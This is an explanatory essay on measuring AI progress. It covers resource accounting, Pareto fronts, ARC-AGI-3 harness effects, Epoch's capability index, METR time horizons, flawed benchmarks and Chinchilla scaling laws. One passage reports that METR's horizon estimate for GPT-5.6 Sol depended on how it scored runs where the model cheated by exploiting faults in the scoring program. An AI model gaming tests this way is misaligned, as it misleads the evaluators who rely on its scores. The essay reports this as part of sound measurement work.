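Comparing results at equal compute also changes the main lesson Brundage drew, that forecasts based on quantitative trends did best. As he marked them, the three Atari score forecasts average 0.12 and the other eight average 0.25, which is no better than guessing. At equal compute the three average 0.45, so his best forecasts become some of his worst. This isn't much of an argument against extending trends, because the record did go roughly where he expected when he extended a line through past records.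 He had forecast what researchers would achieve with whatever machines they could get, rather than how much the methods would improve.

Brundage noted that he had done worse in areas he knew less well. All four of his failed forecasts overestimated progress, but he pointed out that some of his forecasts could only have been wrong in that direction. A prediction that a score will exceed 120% has no upper limit, so a score of 1,000% would still have counted as a success.

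Several of the other forecasts also depended on unstated resources. Brundage thought speech recognition might have met his target with much more data, perhaps a few hundred thousand hours of transcribed speech instead of the usual 20,000 or so. Assuming that much data would have made it a different forecast. On Montezuma's Revenge, a system had already scored well over 120% in one run in 2016, but runs with different random starting values didn't repeat the result, and Brundage refused to count it. A team that can do a hundred runs will get more lucky ones than a team that can do three, so the number of runs is also a resource.

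Only the forecast about A3C specified a resource, and it was among the hardest to judge. Bellemare first assumed that A3C had learned from 320 million frames. On that assumption, Rainbow needed 7 or 8% as many frames to match it, so the forecast narrowly failed. After comparing several papers, he estimated that A3C had used about a billion frames and changed his answer to yes. Neither man disputed the scores, but the verdict depended on how many frames A3C had used, which the original researchers had not clearly reported.

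### Eight resources

Brundage returned to the problem with José Hernández-Orallo, whose work on evaluation he had drawn on in 2015, and four others. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, argue that researchers chase whatever they measure. If they measure only performance, they will put too much work into records and too little into making systems cheaper, more general or easier to reproduce. The paper lists eight resources that a system may need:

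- data
- knowledge, such as rules or features supplied by experts
- software
- hardware
- manipulation, meaning human intervention and supervision
- computation
- network facilities
- time

Brundage's "effort" is spread across several of these, mainly knowledge, manipulation and time. The paper notes that the boundaries are fuzzy. For example, labelling pictures for a training set is human work, but it could also be counted under data. This doesn't matter for the accounting as long as every cost appears somewhere.

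To combine performance and costs, the paper uses a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number that is higher the more a particular user prefers it. With ψ for performance and r for the amount of each resource, the general form is U(ψ, r₁, ..., r₈). In simple cases it splits into a benefit minus a sum of costs:

U = B(ψ) − [C₁(r₁) + C₂(r₂) + ... + C₈(r₈)]

Suppose one system gets 90% of answers right and costs $10,000, while another gets 92% and costs $50,000. The second system costs an extra $20,000 for each percentage point it gains. That is worth paying for a company that earns $30,000 from each point, but not for a researcher who values a point at $5,000. Which system is more advanced therefore depends on whose costs and benefits count.

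The costs also depend on how often people use a system. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate the cost of creating a system, C, from the cost of adapting it to each user or application j:

total cost = C + C¹ + C² + ... + Cⁿ

As the number of users grows, the average cost per user approaches the average cost of adapting the system to each one. Some early speech recognition systems needed hours of customisation for each user, and later ones didn't. In an invented example, the customised system costs $1 million to create and $100 per user, while the general one costs $3 million and $10 per user, so the general one becomes cheaper overall after about 22,000 users. An accuracy score would not measure this saving.

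Some costs fall on people who didn't choose the system. When a company replaces its telephone staff with voice recognition, it saves on wages, but its customers spend longer on the phone. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues want these costs counted too, though they don't explain how to measure ones such as a caller's frustration.

### Pareto fronts

Usually nobody knows the utility function, or different users have different ones, but we can still rule out systems that no sensible user would want. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on performance and on every cost, and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates make up the Pareto front.

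Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, as an example. On a chart of error rates over time, many results after 2014 look pointless because earlier systems had already made fewer errors. The chart doesn't show whether the later systems used fewer resources. When the researchers plotted 22 papers by error and power consumption, most were still off the front, the set of best trade-offs between the two, but some custom chips designed to save energy were on it.

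A front also allows a broader definition of progress. A new system counts if it moves the front outward at a point that some group of users cares about, either by scoring higher or by reaching the same score with fewer resources. According to the paper, some systems slightly behind the front also deserve credit. Such a system might make it easy to trade accuracy for lower resource use, or it might work in a completely different way, which would be useful if the dominant approach stalled.

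A straight line between two systems on a front is accurate only if a mixture of them can reach every point on it. This is true for the Atari average, since a user can run one system on half of the games and the other on the rest, using about half of the compute of each. It is not true for Go, because someone who switches between two Go programs has to train both. The compute adds up while the playing strength only averages out, so the front between the two programs is a staircase.

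This is a geometric version of Brundage's several states of the art. The front gives forecasters the best known score at each level of resources on one date, and a series of fronts shows how the best score at a fixed level changed over time. The record may jump while scores at the low-resource end of the front stay the same, or the reverse. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues add that the low-resource end matters for safety, because a powerful capability that needs few resources is also available to people who would misuse it.

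### Go and Atari on the same chart

The paper tests the approach on five DeepMind board game systems, from the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui to AlphaZero, which played chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Missing information was the first obstacle, since DeepMind's papers reported data and human involvement for all five systems but knowledge only in part. The paper also marks hardware as unreported for all five, although DeepMind had listed AlphaGo's processors, so it presumably counts those under computation.

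They settled on three dimensions, which were performance, compute and human involvement. They measured performance by Elo rating. For compute, they converted all processors to a common unit, with one of Google's second-generation AI chips equal to 36 GPUs or 180 CPUs. They measured human involvement by the Elo rating of the players each system had learned from. This last measure is crude because it doesn't account for the number of games. A thousand games by a champion would get the same value as a million, although the million would take far more effort to collect.

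On these measures, only AlphaGo Lee, the version that played in Seoul, and AlphaGo Zero are on the front. AlphaGo Zero dominates the version that beat Fan because it is stronger, needs less compute and learned without human games. AlphaGo Zero is also stronger than AlphaGo Lee, so AlphaGo Lee must be on the front only because it needed less compute. The researchers conclude that DeepMind had mainly pursued performance.

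AlphaZero isn't on the front, yet many people considered it a breakthrough. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attribute this to its generality, since the earlier systems could play only Go. Their cost formula supports this explanation. A chart of Go results counts AlphaZero's whole cost against its performance in one game, and AlphaZero is missing from the front because Go is the only task considered. For a user who wants programs for Go, chess and shogi, the cost would cover creating AlphaZero's method once and adapting it twice. With AlphaGo Zero, the user would have to find out how to make a Go program play chess. The cost of adaptation is less clear, because the programmers still had to supply each game's rules and represent its positions, and the paper had too little information to quantify this work.

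For Atari, the researchers compared results for about twenty methods, most of them collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Figures for data and performance were usually available, but most papers reported computation only in part, so the researchers often had to estimate it from the type of method or from comparisons in later papers. The front consisted mainly of an old linear method, a method based on evolution strategies (which tries many random variations of a network and moves towards the better ones), and variants of a system called Reactor. The linear method scored poorly but needed so few resources that no other method dominated it.

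They found that Atari researchers had at first given little attention to compute but had more recently begun to care about efficiency. Ape-X wasn't among the systems they compared. Going by Brundage's description, it would have extended the front at the high-compute end, with a record score and very heavy use of compute.

### Cost per task today

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, now publishes something close to what the 2018 paper recommended. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. Connected points show one model at different reasoning levels, which control how long it works on a problem before acting. The curves typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

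When ARC Prize tested reasoning models from the major companies in June 2025, it found no overall winner on the first version of the benchmark, but a Pareto front of accuracy and cost. It recommended OpenAI's o3 for accuracy at a high cost and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a balance of the two. Readers also can't infer the resources used from a model's name alone. ARC Prize warned users of the released o3 not to expect the results of an earlier preview, partly because OpenAI offered them less inference compute. An annual contest with strict limits on compute gives cheap systems separate recognition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% on the second version at $0.20 per task.

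ARC-AGI-3, the latest version, consists of small games without instructions. A system has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people, so the score already accounts for one resource, experience with the game. The Decoder reported that every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched.

In September 2026 the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the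 whole test at six reasoning levels.

| Reasoning level | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

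Of these twelve runs, only the Provider Adapter runs at max and high are on the Pareto front. Going from max to high adds 1.3 percentage points to the score and $1,485 to the cost. Every other run costs more and scores lower than at least one of these two. With the Standard harness, the highest reasoning level scores highest and costs least, contrary to the usual expectation that more thinking costs more. This is probably because a model that works out a game early wastes fewer moves on it.

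The gap between the harnesses is also much larger than most differences between models. OpenAI had found something similar in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest parts of long histories. Changing those two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the amount of text it produced to about a sixth. The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without one company's settings keeps comparisons fair.

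Each side is right about a different forecast. Someone who wants to know what customers can do with Astra should use the result with OpenAI's memory features, since customers have them. Someone comparing companies, or one year with the next, needs scores from the same harness. Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, the most widely shared figures. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that these came from different harnesses. On the harness that gave GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an enormous improvement, but using 99.9% overstates it by 37 points, which come from the change of harness.

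A score can also depend on the human effort put into a harness. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness built by hand by researchers working with Duke University, scored 97.1% on a game the researchers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In the 2018 paper's terms, such a harness has a high adaptation cost, because somebody has to build a new one for each game. OpenAI's memory features work across all the games without that labour, which makes the 99.9% more impressive than a similar score from a hand-built harness.

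### What the dollars measure

A cost in dollars is easy to report but does not measure compute. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes a composite index of benchmark scores together with the average cost per task. Its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score, 53, at $1.99 per task for Argon and $3.26 for Astra. Argon's figure includes a temporary 50% discount from Google. At the standard price Argon costs $3.98, more than Astra, although neither model has changed. Argon also produces 62,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per task and Astra 27,000, so Argon's lower cost with the discount came entirely from lower prices.

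Forecasters need the price to predict who will use these models. To extend a trend in methods, they need the physical quantities behind the price, because prices change with discounts, competition and profit margins as well as with better algorithms. Cost per task also covers only the use of a model. It leaves out the costs of training, data and staff, which companies rarely publish and which are most of what Brundage meant by effort, data and hardware.

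The human cost used in the comparison also depends on what is counted. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. It also calculated the cost of the electricity needed to power a human brain for that long, which comes to 0.067 cents per game. The first figure is about 19,000 times the second, so whether a machine is cheaper than a person could depend on which one is used.

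Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since approached 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026 and, in November, 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. The table has columns for date, company, model and scores, but not for cost or harness. The four scores differ by less than 2.6 points, whereas changing the harness moved Astra's score at its highest reasoning level by 36 points.

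## Comparing performance across domains

When several models score above 97% on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell how much better one is than another. They call the benchmark saturated and move to a harder one, but they can't compare the new scores with the old because nobody knows how many points on one test equal a point on the other. Comparing domains raises the same difficulty. A model that gets 80% of maths questions and 40% of programming questions right may be better at maths, or the maths questions may be easier. Tracking progress over several years or across several domains therefore requires a common scale for different tests.

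### Stitching benchmarks together

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain the method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method resembles an Elo rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. A good score on a hard benchmark raises a model's rating more than a good score on an easy one, and the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores.

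The method depends on testing different models on the same benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral 7B, a small 2023 model, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and GPT-4 scored 92%. On OTIS Mock AIME, a practice exam for a difficult maths contest, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 87%. Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no benchmark in common in this example, but each shares one with GPT-4, so the scores still show that GPT-5 is far ahead. Scores from other models and benchmarks help to estimate the gap. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

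For any model and benchmark, they assume that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point, and it is steep when the questions are all about equally hard.

Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. They then adjust all of these numbers together to minimize the squared gaps between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

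The formula's scale is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every C and D leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving the slopes. So for the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to them. In November 2026, it switched to a Bayesian version of the model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope.

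Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21. For GPT-5 on ARC-AGI, C − D is 4.6, and multiplying by the slope gives 0.966. Since e^(−0.966) is about 0.38, the expected score is 1/1.38, or about 72%.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
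|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same rate of progress on ECI can raise scores much faster on some benchmarks than on others. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. According to Epoch AI, the best model's ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the top score would take two and a half years to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and 11 months on ARC-AGI.

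### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues checked how well their fitted formula reproduced the actual scores. On average, it explained 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. That is good for a model that gives each AI system a single number, but systems with the same number can still perform very differently. In Epoch AI's earlier data, OpenAI's o3-mini and one configuration of Claude Opus 4.1 both have a number of about 138.6, but o3-mini scored 64% on the mock maths exam and Opus scored 40%.

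Models from the same company share some of these differences. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise their models for different things. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same strength in software in later Claude models, though the maths deficit had shrunk to less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

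Epoch AI measures such differences with separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. For maths, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from maths scores alone. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well at maths as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

Forecasters can't use these indices to find out whether AI is improving faster at maths than at software engineering, although the indices look like the separate domain forecasts that Brundage wanted. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. The indices can therefore show only which models are ahead or behind in a domain, and occasional jumps.

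The ECI also measures what is difficult for AI, which can be very different from what is difficult for people. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy but would do little better than chance on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Many models have done well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI, so no single number can rank people and models correctly on both.

The size of a gap between scores is open to dispute. Epoch AI calls the scale linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions create these equal steps, as they do for IQ scores. This seems right, because a different S-shaped curve could produce nearly the same ranking with different distances between scores, which might make a steady trend appear to bend. The scores also depend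 on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

The index also doesn't account for speed or price, and when a model had several scores under different test settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. Part of a rising trend may therefore come from greater resources, as with the Atari records.

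### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, uses a more concrete unit, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a professional two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes.

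METR begins by having professionals do each task and recording how long the successful ones took. For its original suite of about 170 tasks, it had to estimate around 24 of the times because nobody had provided a usable one. It then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and b is a slope. This is almost the same curve as in the ECI, but it uses measured human time instead of an estimated difficulty. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one minute to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from one hour to two.

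The average slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, the curve gives a 35% chance of success on a 200-minute task and about 80% on a 20-minute task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is the figure usually reported. If the curve held up to 99% reliability, the 99% horizon would be about half a minute. A company deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised would care more about these shorter horizons.

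METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a day of an employee's work. The human completion times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor, who doesn't know the organisation, its code or its customers. An experienced employee might do the same task much faster.

The original study found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and perhaps every four months in 2024. After revising its tasks, METR (2026) found the same 196-day doubling time for the whole period, although it reused its original estimates for the oldest models.

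### How far horizons differ

Those tasks were all in software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for the same trend in other domains by reusing published scores on nine benchmarks, and treated Tesla's self-driving software separately. METR fitted both the horizon and the slope for benchmarks that had results for individual tasks or levels of difficulty. For those with only an overall score, it assumed a slope of 0.6 and estimated the horizon that would produce that score.

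| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths and software | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer's screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | no meaningful horizon | none |

METR puts computer use about two years behind the leading group. This agrees with the factor-of-50 gap in levels, which is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling. If both keep growing at the same rate, a forecaster can predict computer use by delaying the software trend by two years.

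A difference in growth rates matters more in the long run. METR found that the horizon for the mock maths exam doubles every three months, which means it grows 16-fold in a year and 256-fold in two. A horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by about half in a year and 2.3-fold in two. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but an exponential trend can still be too slow to matter soon.

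The levels are less certain than they appear in the table. People completed only about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, so METR divided the recorded times by 0.72 to allow for failures. For the maths exam, Thomas Kwa of METR used the length of the exam to estimate how long each question should take, then adjusted for success rates, which he estimated at 98% on the first question and 10% on the last. METR describes the result for any single benchmark as fairly noisy and trusts the overall pattern more.

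A horizon is useful only when longer tasks are also harder for the machine, so it doesn't suit some domains, such as answering questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slow decline would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, but METR doesn't take the figure seriously. A question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to answer, and a person can skip through most of the video. METR found a similar problem with freelance programming jobs, where the price of a job didn't predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed.

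Where both scales apply, they agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues converted their capability estimates into time horizons, and the conversion explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon for models left out of the fit. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it estimated that five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months, close to METR's figure for 2024. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* cautions that the 2024 acceleration on both scales might come from a shared flaw in measurement. Both scales rely on tests that researchers designed with current models in mind, so they aren't fully independent.

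### Above the longest tasks

METR can measure a model's horizon accurately only if its suite contains tasks the model fails. The longest tasks in the original suite took people about 16 hours, and METR considers estimates above that length unreliable. Once a model completes most of the long tasks, the estimate depends on a few failures and on the assumed shape of the curve.

In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the intended task, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Counting such runs as successes rather than failures raises the estimate. METR did not consider the figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings, or about a year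 and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

The ECI has no maximum, but benchmarks that the best models have mastered do little to show which of those models is ahead. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index, and Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Anthropic uses a larger internal version of the index. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of that version's benchmarks were below the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which made the model's score less certain.

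Adding harder benchmarks helps, but their difficulty is uncertain at first. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model scored near zero on them. The uncertainty is therefore greatest for the newest models and tests, which forecasters most want to know about. For example, Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini runs from about 133 to 138, a width equal to four months of progress at the recent rate.

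### Predicting success from what a task demands

The ECI can't predict how a model will do on a new benchmark until other models have taken it, because the benchmark's difficulty is estimated from their scores. José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have worked since 2025 on scales that avoid this problem. They rate how much a task demands of several abilities, such as reasoning or knowledge of a subject. They then use a model's results on rated tasks to estimate the level of demand it can handle for each ability, and compare those levels with a new task's ratings to predict how the model will do.

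For example, suppose a model can usually handle reasoning demands up to 3 and knowledge demands up to 5. It should do well on a task rated 2 for reasoning and 5 for knowledge, but badly on one rated 5 for reasoning and 2 for knowledge. A model with the opposite strengths could have the same average score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues more generally that average accuracy is of little use for explaining why a model succeeds or predicting how its abilities carry over beyond the test.

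This is close to the hierarchy of abilities Brundage sketched in 2015. It would also let a forecaster list a job's demands and predict when models will meet them. But the forecast could be wrong if the job depends on something nobody rated, such as noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing, because a model could then meet every listed demand and still fail.

### Faulty tests

A scale can also fail because the tests behind it are wrong. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified as a checked version of an earlier benchmark, and for a time it was the best-known measure of programming ability. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit and said the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

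OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model could fail these tests by fixing the bug in its own way, or pass them by remembering the original fix. Because faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, nobody can infer a model's real ability from its score. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

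Faults like these affect any scale built on the benchmark. Ho and colleagues had included SWE-bench Verified in their fit, and METR had used it in its comparison of domains. Combining dozens of benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in one of them, but not of a fault they share. Epoch AI says, for instance, that developers can optimise their models for popular benchmarks, and that there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively.

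### Scores and real work

AI looks much less capable on tests of paid work than on the indices. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, measures how often an agent completes a real freelance project to a standard a client would accept. When the index launched, the best agent scored 2.5%, Rachyl Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By mid-2026 the figure was still below 5%, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of 91 office tasks, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%, The Decoder reported.

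These figures are low partly because the grading is strict. A project that is 90% finished counts as a failure, so a model could improve a great deal before its success rate rose. In the ECI formula, such a test has a high difficulty, and the models are still on the flat part at the bottom of the curve. The Decoder noted that weaker models on AA-Briefcase overlooked relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details scattered across several sources.

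Newer models haven't closed the gap. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores, on tasks from its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees. An earlier report, which Epoch AI's *Kelly Hong* summarises, found that leading models handled well-defined tasks reliably but failed at the more open-ended parts. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reached a similar, tentative conclusion about research projects.

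Benchmark designers need tasks that a computer can score easily, and developers can train models by trial and error on the same kind of task. METR therefore expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same domain, but it doesn't know whether the gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. If the horizon on real tasks is always a tenth of the benchmark horizon, progress on them will follow the benchmark trend with a delay of a little over a year, assuming the horizon doubles every four months. If the horizon on real tasks grows more slowly, the delay will keep growing, and benchmark trends will be a poor guide to when a job can be automated.

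### What counts as a domain

For forecasting, a domain is better defined as a set of tasks where results on some predict results on the others. A common scoring method or subject isn't enough. Ho and colleagues found that SWE-bench Verified predicted METR's time horizons less accurately than guessing the average would have, although both consist largely of programming. The comparison included few models, but it is a reason not to assume that two tests belong together because they cover the same subject.

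By that standard, much of what language models do forms one loose domain, because a single number predicts a large part of their scores in maths, science and programming. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed essentially the same data and found that a general factor and a second factor explained most of the variation. He called the second factor "Claudiness", meaning strength in programming combined with weakness in maths and vision.

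However, high correlations across several years can exaggerate how much one skill predicts another, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Any two abilities that improved between 2023 and 2026 will be correlated, even if progress in one did nothing for the other. A harder test is whether a model that is unusually good at maths for its release date is also unusually good at programming, and Claude's record shows that it need not be.

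The correlations also come mostly from language models, which the same companies train on similar data with similar methods, and a better method can improve many skills at once. Tesla's driving software, which comes from a different developer and learns from different data, improved far more slowly in METR's comparison. METR also notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, require skills that its benchmarks mostly don't cover. A forecaster could reasonably use progress in maths to predict progress in programming, but has little basis for using it to predict progress in nursing.

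## How performance depends on compute and data

Researchers have measured the effects of compute and data most carefully for language models. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Its error is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

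A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, data or compute. Laboratories use these laws to estimate the result of an expensive training run from many cheap ones. Scaling laws come close to the forecasts Brundage wanted, but they cover only data and hardware, not effort.

### A formula for the loss

The best-known law comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

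L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the results.

- E is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. After "she ordered a cup of", the next word could be "tea" or "coffee".
- A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters.
- B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

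The exponents are about 0.35, so doubling N removes about a fifth of the second term, however large it is. Each doubling therefore removes a smaller amount than the one before.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had earlier recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to Kaplan's team using the same training schedule for every run, which made short runs perform worse than they could have.

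Kaplan's advice had shaped the field. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, over 7 points more than Gopher. A forecaster who knew Gopher's compute budget and relied on the scaling law of the time would have underestimated the performance that compute could achieve.

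### Two budgets, and a shortage of text

The formula was better than its published constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colours on one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published curve didn't fit them. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded an important exponent. The published curve also implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected curve agrees with Chinchilla:

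L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The next table applies it to Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations and to a budget 100 times as large. For the larger budget, the table shows the best split between parameters and text, and what happens if the developer can't get more text.

| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
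| Gopher's budget | 72 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.081 | 0.077 | 1.974 |
| 100 times as much | 766 billion | 12.5 trillion | 0.035 | 0.034 | 1.886 |
| 100 times as much, no extra text | 7.2 trillion | 1.33 trillion | 0.016 | 0.077 | 1.910 |
| Unlimited, no extra text | unlimited | 1.33 trillion | 0 | 0.077 | 1.894 |

With enough text, 100 times the compute lowers the loss by 0.088. Without it, the loss falls by only 0.064, to 1.910. Most of the extra compute is then wasted, because a developer with plenty of text could reach the same loss with about 19 times Gopher's compute. No amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.894 on 1.33 trillion tokens. The formula assumes that every token is new, but developers can also reuse text, so in practice the loss could fall somewhat below this limit.

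Small differences in loss like these can matter a great deal. The same formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.026 lower than Gopher's (1.974 against 2.000), yet Chinchilla was clearly the better model. A developer who split the budget well could have matched Gopher's loss with about half the compute.

The levels in the table are less certain than the differences between them. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, more than the entire effect of the text shortage. DeepMind's original constants, even unrounded, predict a loss of 1.807 for the 766-billion-parameter model instead of 1.886. The two curves come from overlapping data, but at this scale they differ by almost as much as the gain from 100 times the compute.

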